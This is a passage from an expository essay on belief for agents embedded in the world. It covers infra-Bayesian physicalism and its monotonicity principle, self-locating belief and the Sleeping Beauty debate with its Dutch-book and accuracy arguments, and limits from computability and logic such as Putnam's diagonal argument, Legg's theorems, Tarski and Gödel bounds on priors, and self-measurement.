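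The dependence can also be partial. Suppose a lamp lights with chance 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with chance 0.2 if it outputs 0. In either case, the lamp lights with chance at least 0.2 and stays dark with chance at least 0.1, so the two distributions overlap by 0.3. The theory then gives a chance of at least 0.7 that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel call the general calculation the *bridge transform*.

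The physicalist agent knows her own source code, so she can search each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. The inputs the code receives there are what she should expect to observe if the hypothesis is true. She needs no separate bridge rule, and she can ignore a universe in which her code never runs. She can also ask how she came to exist, and count her existence as evidence for the theory of evolution, which explains it. That question makes no sense for an agent like AIXI, whose hypotheses cover only its own actions and percepts.

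### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but not that one isn't. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further programs. But the agent judges by the worst case. If it would be bad for a program to run, she can't rule out that it is already running, so running it again cannot make her situation worse. This is the *monotonicity principle*. For a selfish agent, it implies that no fate is worse than death and that an extra copy of herself is never a disadvantage. More generally, the agent cannot count the existence of anything as bad, though most people think that some lives are worse than no life.

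Kosoy and Appel call this odd and list four responses, in rough order of plausibility. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so they may need a different theory. The formalism may be wrong. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, in which case she need not rank it as the worst outcome. Finally, we might accept the principle.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the problem to worst-case reasoning itself. Imagine an agent who can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him. Suppose she thinks that each additional identical copy of a torture victim adds less badness than the last. Since she assumes the worst about whatever she hasn't observed, she assumes that it already contains vast numbers of copies of this victim. One more adds almost no badness, so she chooses the ice cream. A reply in the comments points out that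 the argument works only if she allows that any computation might be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows this, but infra-Bayesianism alone doesn't require it. The reply seems right to me, though infra-Bayesian physicalism still has the problem.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a repair, a *conservative* bridge transform that keeps only the possibilities in which as few programs as possible are running, along with what consistency requires. The agent can then believe that a program is not running, and the monotonicity principle no longer follows. But the new transform loses an attractive property of the old one, that learning more about the world never adds possibilities. An agent that begins with no information even becomes confident that physics and computation are unrelated.

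Nobody has proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, which is a more serious gap for a theory meant to rival Bayesian learning. The essay on the conservative transform calls this the biggest hole in the theory. Its author also concedes that formal guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, which restore some of the protection a dualistic agent has. An agent also can't always tell where she is by searching for her own code. If the code runs in two places on the same inputs, she finds herself in both, and Kosoy and Appel suggest that predicting which copy's experiences will be hers may require a further theory.

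## Beliefs about where and when one is

An agent whose code runs in two places could know everything about the world and still not know which place she is in. Philosophers have discussed this kind of ignorance for decades, mostly using examples about ordinary people.

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to warn the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten his name, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and carried on looking for him. He stopped only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes such beliefs as being about one's position in the world, not about what the world is like in itself.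 "Position" here includes who one is and what time it is.

In 1979 David Lewis gave a purer example. Two gods know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and he could not find out by learning more facts about the world, because he already knows them all.

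Lewis proposed spreading credence over *centered worlds*. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked, like a map with an arrow for "you are here". The gods are certain of the map but unsure where to put the arrow. Lewis thought decision theory would hardly change if we replaced possible worlds with centered ones.

Some philosophers deny that these beliefs are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever compare Perry to someone who knows that Clark Kent is making a mess but doesn't realize that Clark Kent is Superman. They may be right that both puzzles need the same theory of what beliefs are about. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is now general agreement that the Bayesian rules for changing credences need amending whichever theory is correct.

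### Evidence that goes out of date

Wolfgang Schwarz calls conditioning "clearly inadequate" for credences about one's own position. At half past eleven, a professor is certain that it is not yet noon. Conditioning never lowers a credence of 1, so if she only conditions, she will still be certain of this at noon, when it is false. Conditioning suits claims whose truth value stays fixed while the evidence comes in, such as claims about the atomic number of lead. Namjoong Kim showed in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule does no better than conditioning with claims whose truth value changes.

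An agent who uses only dated claims, such as "the meeting starts at noon on Friday", has beliefs whose truth value never changes, but she still needs to know what time it is now to act on them. As Schwarz points out, she cannot sense this directly. The light receptors in her eyes respond to a wall in the same way whenever and wherever she looks at it. AIXI avoids the problem because its evidence is a complete, ordered record of its actions and observations, so it can work out the time by counting the entries.

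Philosophers have suggested several repairs. Suppose that on Wednesday the professor has credence 0.7 that it is raining today. On Kim's approach, she adjusts the claim for the time that has passed, so on Thursday she has credence 0.7 that it rained yesterday. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham have her first update her credences about the world, including the dated claim that it rains on Wednesday, and then work out her credences about where and when she is. Michael Titelbaum lets her carry over only her credences in claims whose truth value she is certain has not changed. All these methods give the same sensible answer if she knows that exactly one day has passed, but cases in which she has lost track of time are harder.

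### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000). On Sunday, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget waking. Next they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, and she cannot tell this awakening from the first. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

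Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, since both awakenings feel the same and take place in the same world. She should therefore give "tails and Monday" the same credence as "tails and Tuesday". If she instead learned that it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal credence, since the coin is fair and nobody would have tossed it yet. So "heads and Monday" must have the same credence as "tails and Monday". These three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and heads is true in only one of them.

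David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2, and she knew that she would wake up at least once whatever happened. Waking up therefore gives her no new evidence about the coin, and without new evidence she should not change that credence.

Both answers have a drawback. On Elga's view, Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall to 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn nothing new about the world and her mind will be working perfectly. This violates even a very cautious version of Reflection. Elga accepts the violation and explains that when Beauty wakes, she regards the time as relevant to the coin toss in a way she did not on Sunday. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and zero given that it is Tuesday, so her overall credence is the weighted average, 1/3.

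Lewis divides the credence in tails equally between the two days, so "heads and Monday" gets 1/2 and "tails and Monday" gets 1/4. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, conditioning raises her credence in heads to 2/3, although the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both standard positions, and others have taken a similar view:

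| | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| David Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bostrom | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Most published papers on the case favour 1/3, but Schwarz was still defending Lewis's answer in 2025.

A simple Dutch book counts against the figure of 2/3. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $1 ticket on tails for 50 cents. On Monday, after she learns what day it is, he sells her a $1 ticket on heads for 67 cents. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 17 cents. Kai Draper and Joel Pust published an argument of this kind in 2008.

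The third position has trouble with irrelevant details. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, imagine that Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, and does not know which colour comes first. The two coin results and two colour orders give four equally likely worlds. If she wakes in blue, she can exclude only the world where the coin lands heads and Monday's pyjamas are red. If she then updates her credences about worlds by conditioning, as Halpern and Meacham suggest, her credence in heads becomes 1/3, because heads is true in one of the three remaining worlds. The same happens if she wakes in red, so she knows before she looks at her pyjamas that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever colour she sees.

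### The same ticket at every awakening

Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty a $1 ticket on heads at every awakening, for x dollars each. If she always buys, she gains 1 − x when the coin lands heads and loses 2x when it lands tails. On Sunday, the expected value of this plan is

½(1 − x) − ½(2x) = (1 − 3x)/2

so she breaks even at a price of 1/3, or about 33 cents.

Christopher Hitchcock used this in 2004 to construct a Dutch book against a Beauty who pays 50 cents on the dollar when she wakes:

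| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday, she pays $1.50 for a ticket worth $3 if tails | −$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| At each awakening, she pays $1 for a ticket worth $2 if heads | +$1.00 | −$2.00 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. He can take the same drug, sleep and wake when she does, and offer the second ticket every time he wakes.

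This condition defeats the obvious bets against a credence of 1/3. A bookmaker might sell her a ticket on heads for 50 cents on Sunday, then try to buy one back for 33 cents on Monday. But if he makes the second offer only on Mondays, and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and her price returns to 50 cents. If he also makes the offer on Tuesday, then when the coin lands tails he pays her 33 cents twice and she makes a profit.

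Hitchcock's bets seem to show that Beauty's credence should be 1/3, but Frank Arntzenius noticed that the argument from them needs a further premise. He compared her two awakenings to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Beauty can be confident that she will do the same thing at every awakening, because she will have the same beliefs and desires and reason in the same way. Whether she should take this into account depends on her decision theory.

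Evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula, tells her to treat her choice as evidence. If she buys a ticket now and the coin has landed tails, she has bought or will buy another, and her total loss is 2x. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, her calculation is therefore exactly the one she made on Sunday, and she pays no more than 33 cents. Causal decision theory tells her to count only what her present choice brings about. She can't control what she does at the other awakening, so she counts only one ticket. With the same credence of 1/2, she pays up to 50 cents. The same reasoning with a credence of 1/3 gives the rest of this table:

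| Credence in heads on waking | Highest price under causal theory | Highest price under evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| 1/3 | 33 cents | 20 cents |

A price of 20 cents is as bad as a price of 50 cents. R. A. Briggs constructed the matching Dutch book, in which the bookmaker bets the other way. On Sunday, Beauty pays $1.50 for a ticket worth $3 if the coin lands heads. At each awakening, she accepts 50 cents for a promise to pay $2.50 if it landed heads. If the coin landed heads, she gains $1.50 on the first bet and loses $2 on the second. If it landed tails, she loses $1.50 on the first bet and collects 50 cents twice. Either way, she loses 50 cents overall.

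Briggs also proved the converse for both combinations that lead to 33 cents. No bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a causal reasoner who follows the general rule behind the answer 1/3, or for an evidential reasoner who follows a general rule behind the answer 1/2. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at awakenings she cannot tell apart, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. Betting arguments can therefore establish what Beauty should pay for a bet, but not what she should believe. The price a dualistic agent will pay reveals her credence if she meets each bet once, but Beauty's price of 33 cents is compatible with either credence until we know which decision theory she follows.

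One could try to settle the matter by first arguing for a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* gives an example in which Beauty wins $60 if the coin lands heads and loses $80 over two awakenings if it lands tails. With credence 1/2 in heads, an evidential reasoner expects to lose $10 by betting, so she refuses. The paper maintains that Beauty should reason causally instead. If that is right, Hitchcock's bets do count against a credence of 1/2.

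Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, attacks the other combination with a variant of the case in which evidential reasoners fall victim to a Dutch book whether their answer is 1/2 or 1/3. His argument requires that Beauty's choice is evidence about what she does at awakenings where her information is different but symmetrical. This could cause trouble in the pyjama case, where a Beauty who updates as Halpern and Meacham suggest has credence 1/3 once she sees that she is wearing blue. If she also expects to bet the same way when she wears red, her evidential price falls to 20 cents, and Briggs's bets work against her. She can escape by denying that her choice in blue is evidence about her choice in red, but this is hard to defend because the colours are irrelevant.

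### Total and average accuracy

Accuracy arguments do not mention bets, so they might seem able to decide between the answers. Suppose Beauty has credence x in heads whenever she wakes, and we measure her inaccuracy by the Brier score. If the coin lands tails, she holds the same inaccurate belief on two days, and we can either add the penalties or average them:

- Expected total: ½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²). The slope is 3x − 1, so the lowest value is at x = 1/3.
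- Expected average: ½(1 − x)² + ½x². The slope is 2x − 1, so the lowest value is at x = 1/2.

A credence of 1/3 has a lower expected total penalty than a credence of 1/2 (0.333 against 0.375), but a higher expected average penalty (0.278 against 0.250).

Kierland and Monton give a reason for each method. Beauty may want all her opinions to be accurate, in which case an error she makes twice should count twice. Or she may care only about the accuracy of her current opinion. Since she does not know which awakening this is, her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the awakenings this might be. Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for either aim and regard both as permissible.

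Ordinary agents never have to choose between minimizing total and minimizing average penalty, because the two methods give different credences only when the number of opinions an agent has depends on the fact in question. Kierland and Monton consider someone who has an opinion about a biased coin at two times, however the coin lands. If it lands heads two thirds of the time, a credence of 2/3 in heads minimizes both her total and her average penalty.

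Briggs argued that this choice, too, should follow from one's decision theory. The best answer is 1/3 under the measure of expected inaccuracy that Briggs thinks suits causal reasoners, and 1/2 under the one Briggs thinks suits evidential reasoners. If Briggs is right, the betting and accuracy arguments agree again once Beauty has chosen a decision theory. But their agreement is weaker support than it was for the dualistic agent, because both arguments now depend on the same disputed premise.

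### What to count

The two sides may disagree only about which of two figures to call Beauty's credence in heads. If the researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 tosses will land heads, and Beauty will wake about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. Everyone accepts that heads comes up in about half of the tosses and about a third of the awakenings.

Peter Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, develops a version of this reply. He gives credence 1/2 to the claim that the coin landed heads, which is about the world, and 1/3 to the claim that it landed heads and today is Monday, which is partly about Beauty's position. This keeps what is attractive in both answers. But when Beauty wakes, she is certain that the two claims are either both true or both false, and coherence normally requires her to give such claims equal credence. Lewis avoids the conflict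 by denying that claims about the world are just a special kind of claim about one's position, so the two credences no longer belong to a single system.

The reply also works less well when the choice of what to count affects what Beauty should believe about the rest of the world. Kierland and Monton imagine that if the coin lands tails, God creates an exact copy of Beauty on an exact copy of the Earth. Many who answer 1/3 in the original case feel they must give the same answer here, since they see no important difference between two awakenings on different days and two on different planets. If God makes 999 copies instead of one, their reasoning reduces the credence in heads to about one in a thousand.

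Suppose someone starts with odds of one to a trillion trillion in favour of the hypothesis that the whole world splits into a billion duplicates every second. If she multiplies the odds by the number of people she might be, they will be about a thousand to one in favour after three seconds, although she has observed nothing new. Arntzenius, who accepts the answer 1/3 for the copies, told Kierland and Monton that he gives such hypotheses a prior of exactly zero. They object that he could then never come to believe one, even if God appeared and told everybody it was true.

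Kierland and Monton recommend a credence of 1/2 in heads in the copy case, because they think Beauty has no reason to care how accurate other people's beliefs are. But they allow either answer when both awakenings are her own. Her credence may then depend on whether the second awakening would be hers or a copy's, which seems to have nothing to do with the coin.

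## What logic and computability rule out

A better prior or rule might fix some of the failures described so far, but theorems of logic and computer science show that others cannot be fixed. Most of these theorems apply to any agent that a computer could run, whether or not the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic could not succeed. Carnap hoped to define how strongly any given evidence confirms any given hypothesis. Putnam thought such a definition would be a design for a "universal learning machine". He required that the machine eventually pick up every pattern a computer program can generate, and that a computer be able to run it. He proved that no prior of Carnap's kind meets both conditions.

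Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any computable predictor of a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, calculate its probability for a 1. If this is above one half, write a 0, and otherwise write a 1. Laplace's formula, which forecasts a 1 with probability (ones + 1)/(bits + 2), leads to this sequence:

| Bits so far | Forecast of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
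|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The bits alternate forever, but the predictor never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above one half. Its total log loss therefore grows by at least one bit at every step, while a program that predicts the alternation with certainty has zero loss.

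We could give half the prior weight to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 1. The first forecast of a 1 is then 3/4, so the construction outputs a 0, which refutes the new hypothesis. The full sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and alternates again from the third bit on. Every further patch produces another predictor with its own bad sequence.

Oakes used the same construction against calibration. Putnam also showed that if the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, and some other computable predictor therefore gets every bit right, so the agent cannot claim that nobody could have done better.

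The argument does not assume that nature is computable. The methods an agent could switch to are all computable, and the argument shows that none of them does as well as all the others whatever the world is like. But it applies only if the patterns to be learned include the one constructed to defeat her method. Carnap replied to Putnam that no physicist would take seriously a law about, say, the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, and that he cared only about laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. A program can list all the deterministic laws of this kind, and a computable mixture of them learns every one, so the sequence that defeats this mixture follows no such law.

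Putnam believed that only probabilistic methods had this defect. Scientists could instead use the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and they would eventually settle on the true one if anyone ever proposed it. Sterkenburg replied in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that this rule needs someone to supply the hypotheses. No program can generate a list that covers every computable pattern and contains only hypotheses that always make a prediction. If scientists are given such a list, a Bayesian can be given it too and will learn just as well. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer another method to conditioning.

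### Why the Solomonoff prior does not escape

The Solomonoff prior leads to correct predictions on every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument implies that no computer can calculate those predictions. Defenders of the prior can still hope that it is computable in some weaker sense that is good enough.

AIXI's hypotheses are the probability assignments that a computer can approximate from below. One of them, the Solomonoff prior, is an average over all of them, so it seems to be as good as every other member of this natural class. The fully computable assignments include no such average, because Putnam's construction would defeat it.

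But the agent predicts with conditional probabilities, and these are ratios. If ξ(x) is the prior probability of the bits x, and x1 is x followed by a 1, then

forecast of a 1 after x = ξ(x1) / ξ(x)

A computer can approximate the numerator and denominator from below. But when its estimate of the denominator rises, its estimate of the ratio falls, so nobody can tell whether the current estimate of the ratio is too high or too low.

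Sterkenburg proves that no computer can approach the predictor's forecasts from below, whatever method of calculation it uses. If one could, we could write 1s until the calculation showed that the forecast of another 1 was above one half, write a 0, and start again. Each wait would end, because a sequence that continued with 1s for ever would be computable, and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The sequence we wrote would also be computable, but the predictor would favour the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns all such sequences.

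The forecasts are limit-computable, but no predictor is best among all limit-computable ones. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate any such predictor's forecasts and use Putnam's construction against them to write a sequence that some other limit-computable predictor gets right. The same thing happens with stronger oracles, at every level of the standard hierarchy.

Using approximations doesn't help either. The agent has to stop calculating at some point and make a forecast. If a computable rule determines when she stops, she is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to her. If no computable rule does, it is misleading to say that a computer can approximate her method.

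Reflective oracles avoid the construction by randomizing, but this works only against machines limited to the same oracle. A machine with a halting oracle could calculate the forecasts precisely enough to defeat them.

A mixture can still be nearly as good as every member of a weaker class. For example, an agent can average all the predictors that answer within some time limit, but this takes her longer than the limit. The extra time can be small, as it was for the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues.

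### Powerful predictors must be complex

A more modest goal is a predictor that learns only the simple sequences. Legg worked out what this would require in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of its shortest program. His predictors have unlimited time and memory. They predict a specific next bit rather than a probability, and they learn a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes.

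Adding a few instructions to any predictor gives a program that outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is always wrong on the sequence this program generates, and the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that does not depend on n.

Legg also showed that predictors close to this minimum exist, with a complexity of at most

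n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1)

plus a constant. For n = 100, this is about 114 bits. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. It runs all the programs of that length until this many have produced enough output, ignores the rest, and follows one that fits the data. No program can calculate the stored number for every n. If one could, we could build a predictor whose complexity grew only like log n, and Legg's lower bound excludes that.

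The bound on complexity is not very demanding in itself, since a thousand bits is only 125 bytes, or about two short sentences of text. Legg's other result is more troubling. For any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, no one can prove in the system that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n.

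To see why, suppose a program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some predictor is this powerful, and then outputs that predictor. The program has to contain only the axioms and the number n, so its length grows like log n. But a predictor this powerful has no description much shorter than n bits, so for large n the search must fail. This argument assumes that the system proves no false claims of this kind, which consistency alone does not ensure. Legg estimated that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

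Such predictors may still exist, and an agent may be one, but she cannot prove it from those axioms. The sequences that cause the difficulty are also extremely hard to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n, but this predictor is too slow to be practical. A fast predictor still fails on the sequence that reverses each of its forecasts, which takes little longer to compute than the forecasts themselves.

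### No computer can be coherent about arithmetic

Putnam and Legg were concerned with success in learning, but coherence has limits even before the agent has learned anything. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a coherent agent who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic must give credence 1 to the correct output of every computation that finishes.

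Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program can compute a coherent prior for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in a language that can also describe observations. Coherence here requires only that the agent give credence 1 to whatever the axioms prove, and that her credences add up across claims that the axioms prove incompatible. The result does not follow immediately from the fact that no program can decide which sentences the axioms prove, because a coherent prior may also give credence 1 to sentences they do not prove.

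If a computer could calculate such credences, it could go through all the sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint credence of its choices positive. At least one option always works, and a sufficiently precise calculation will reveal one. The chosen sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, and they settle every question in the language. The computer could thus produce a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in its usual modern form, rules out.

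A computer also cannot produce lower bounds that converge to the credences. The credence in a sentence is 1 minus the credence in its negation, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. With both bounds, a computer could calculate the credences to any precision, which we have just seen is impossible.

Limit-computable priors of this kind exist. One can be built by going through the sentences in order and accepting each unless the axioms and earlier choices refute it. A computer can guess that there is no refutation and change its guess if it finds one. This gives every sentence a credence of 0 or 1, so the agent has nothing to learn from conditioning. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several such assignments, starting from different claims about what the agent will observe, and average them.

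They object that nobody can tell how close the calculation has come at any stage: "a miss here is as good as a mile". That is a fair objection to using the prior directly. It is weaker if the agent's beliefs are useful before they converge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes computable reasoners, called logical inductors, whose credences are coherent only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues suggest another weaker requirement, that an agent who has learned both A and "A implies B" should be certain of B. She could then be ignorant of logical connections she has not yet noticed.

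### Certainty about the ordinary numbers

These priors leave open which numbers the agent is thinking about. The Peano axioms hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also in *nonstandard models*, which contain extra numbers larger than all of these. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir excluded the extra numbers by requiring an agent to give credence 1 to every arithmetical sentence true of the ordinary ones.

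This implies Gaifman's condition. The agent's credence that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of her credence that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. The condition seems harmless if there are no numbers besides 0, 1, 2 and so on.

But a coherent agent who meets Gaifman's condition must be certain whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Anyone can check a single even number by calculation, and the axioms prove the result, so she is certain about each case. If no number is a counterexample, her credence that one of the first n numbers is a counterexample is zero for every n, and Gaifman's condition then makes her certain that the conjecture is true. If there is a counterexample, she is certain that the conjecture is false. By repeating the argument for more complicated sentences, Mercier and colleagues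 prove that an agent who meets the condition gives credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula could define this agent's credences, then the formula for "has credence 1" would pick out exactly those sentences, so her credences are not *arithmetically definable*. Limit-computable credences are arithmetically definable, and so are credences that a machine could compute with any finite tower of halting oracles, where each oracle determines whether machines using the one below it halt. The agent therefore cannot be any of these machines.

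Gaifman and Snir knew this, and proposed that a prior should count as definable if its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", are definable, since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, which was to let the agent have credences in mathematically complex hypotheses. The objection seems right for a theory of logical uncertainty, although an agent who only wants to predict observations may not need more than this weaker kind of definability.

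Giving up Gaifman's condition also has a drawback. The agent may then be certain of each individual number that it has a given property, yet doubt that all numbers have it. Logicians regard this as consistent with the axioms, because an exception could be one of the extra numbers that the axioms allow, but most people would find it strange.

### Credences about one's own credences

Tarski's theorem also creates a problem for agents who can describe themselves. Caie's claim P is true exactly when the agent's credence in P is below 0.5. If a coherent agent is always certain of her exact credence in P, a contradiction follows.

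In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that she can keep coherence and come extremely close to perfect self-knowledge. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, they ask for a slightly weaker principle. Writing C for her credences, it requires, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

if a < C(A) < b, then C("a < C(A) < b") = 1

She is therefore certain that her credence lies in every open interval that contains it, however narrow, though not necessarily certain of its exact value. They proved that, for any consistent theory that can express such claims, some coherent assignment extends the theory and satisfies this principle.

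The proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. It maps each possible assignment to the set of coherent assignments that would describe it correctly in this sense. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some assignment belongs to its own set, which means it describes itself correctly. The argument would fail if the principle required exact values, because an arbitrarily small change in a credence could then force a large change in the credences about it.

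Under the principle, if the agent's credence in P were 0.4, she would be certain that it lay between 0.3 and 0.45. She would therefore be certain that P was true, so her credence would have to be 1. If it were 0.6, she would be certain that P was false, so it would have to be 0. If it is exactly 0.5, she is certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but she can't tell from any such interval whether it is below 0.5. She gives that possibility a credence of 0.5, which matches her credence in P, so there is no contradiction.

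In doing this, she violates Gaifman's condition. She has credence 0.5 that her credence in P is below 0.5. If it is, then it is below 0.5 by more than 1/n for some whole number n, so she also has credence 0.5 that such an n exists. But for each particular n, she is certain that her credence in P is less than 1/n away from 0.5. She therefore gives credence 0.5 to the possibility that it falls short of 0.5 by an amount smaller than every ordinary fraction.

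The assignment is also uncomputable, since it is coherent about arithmetic. It does not make her accurate about P, which is false because her credence is not below 0.5. The result shows that coherence and detailed self-description are compatible, which matters if we want a situated agent to have beliefs about her own mind. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors are computable, and they likewise avoid the paradoxes of self-reference by having probabilistic beliefs about self-referential claims.

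### Observers inside what they observe

More computing power would overcome some of these limits but would not give an agent a complete view of a world that contains her. Thomas Breuer argued in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system she is part of.

Suppose a room contains only a lamp, which is on or off, and a notebook with one box, which is ticked or blank. If the lamp and the box can vary independently, the room has four possible states. The notebook has only two, so it can't record which of the four is actual. A larger notebook doesn't help, because every extra box also adds to the possible states of the room. In general, the notebook can't distinguish between two states of the room in which its own contents are the same.

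Breuer's argument depends on there being two such states. If the laws of nature linked every detail of the room to the notebook, a complete record would be possible. The argument still allows the notebook to record the lamp's state perfectly well. It is also consistent with quining, since a program can contain its own source code without containing a record of everything around it.

David Wolpert defines the abilities of an observer by the questions she can answer. In Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, an *inference device* is a pair of functions on the possible histories of the universe. In history u, X(u) is the question the agent considers and Y(u) is her answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, there is a question x such that

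whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ

Observing, predicting, remembering and controlling something all have this structure.

Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to light exactly when the forecaster answers no, and then asks her whether it will light. Her answer will be wrong, because the lamp stays dark if she says yes and lights if she says no. The definition implies that no device can infer the opposite of its own answer.

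Logic also limits how well two agents can predict each other. Suppose Ann is asked whether Bob will answer yes, and Bob is asked whether Ann will answer no. If both are right, Ann answers yes exactly when Bob does, and Bob answers yes exactly when Ann answers no, which is impossible. So Ann and Bob cannot both be reliable if both questions can come up in the same history. Wolpert emphasizes that limits of this kind hold whatever the laws of physics are. They would apply even in a finite universe without quantum effects or chaos, and even to agents more powerful than any computer.

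It is debatable how much this reveals about physics. Wolpert regards the results as constraints on any universe that contains agents who acquire information. Breuer concluded from his own theorem that an observer cannot measure certain quantum correlations between herself and an outside system. Wolpert also has a result about two devices' chances of error that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but he presents the resemblance as a formal one.

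A sceptic can object that the lamp's behaviour is not hidden from anyone. A bystander who knows the wiring can easily predict whether it will light. The forecaster can too, if she answers no while believing that it will light, and Wolpert's model excludes this only by requiring her to believe her answer. On this view, the theorem limits which questions an agent can answer truthfully, not which facts she can know. The lamp example supports the sceptic, but Breuer's limit is harder to dismiss because it concerns what any record inside the room can contain, whatever the observer does with it.

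More usefully for a theory of belief, Wolpert extends his definition into an account of knowledge that does not assume logical omniscience. In many formal models, an agent who knows the product of two huge primes automatically knows the primes, because the product implies them. Wolpert's account requires an agent to be able to answer questions correctly, and it allows the agent to know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B.

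### Which ideals survive

The theorems apply to different agents and leave different things possible:

| Limit | Agents it applies to | What it forbids | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's argument | All computable methods, Bayesian or not | Learning every computable pattern | Learning all the patterns in a narrower class |
| Legg's theorems | All computable predictors | Learning all sequences up to a high complexity with a simple method, or with one that is provably so powerful | Complex methods that succeed without a proof |
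| Gödel's limit on priors | Computable agents with credences about arithmetic | Full coherence | Coherence in the limit |
| Tarski's limit on priors | Agents whose credences arithmetic can define | Gaifman's condition | Coherence with the axioms |
| Self-measurement | Agents inside the system they observe | A complete record of the present state, and reliable answers to some questions about themselves | Accurate beliefs about much of the world |

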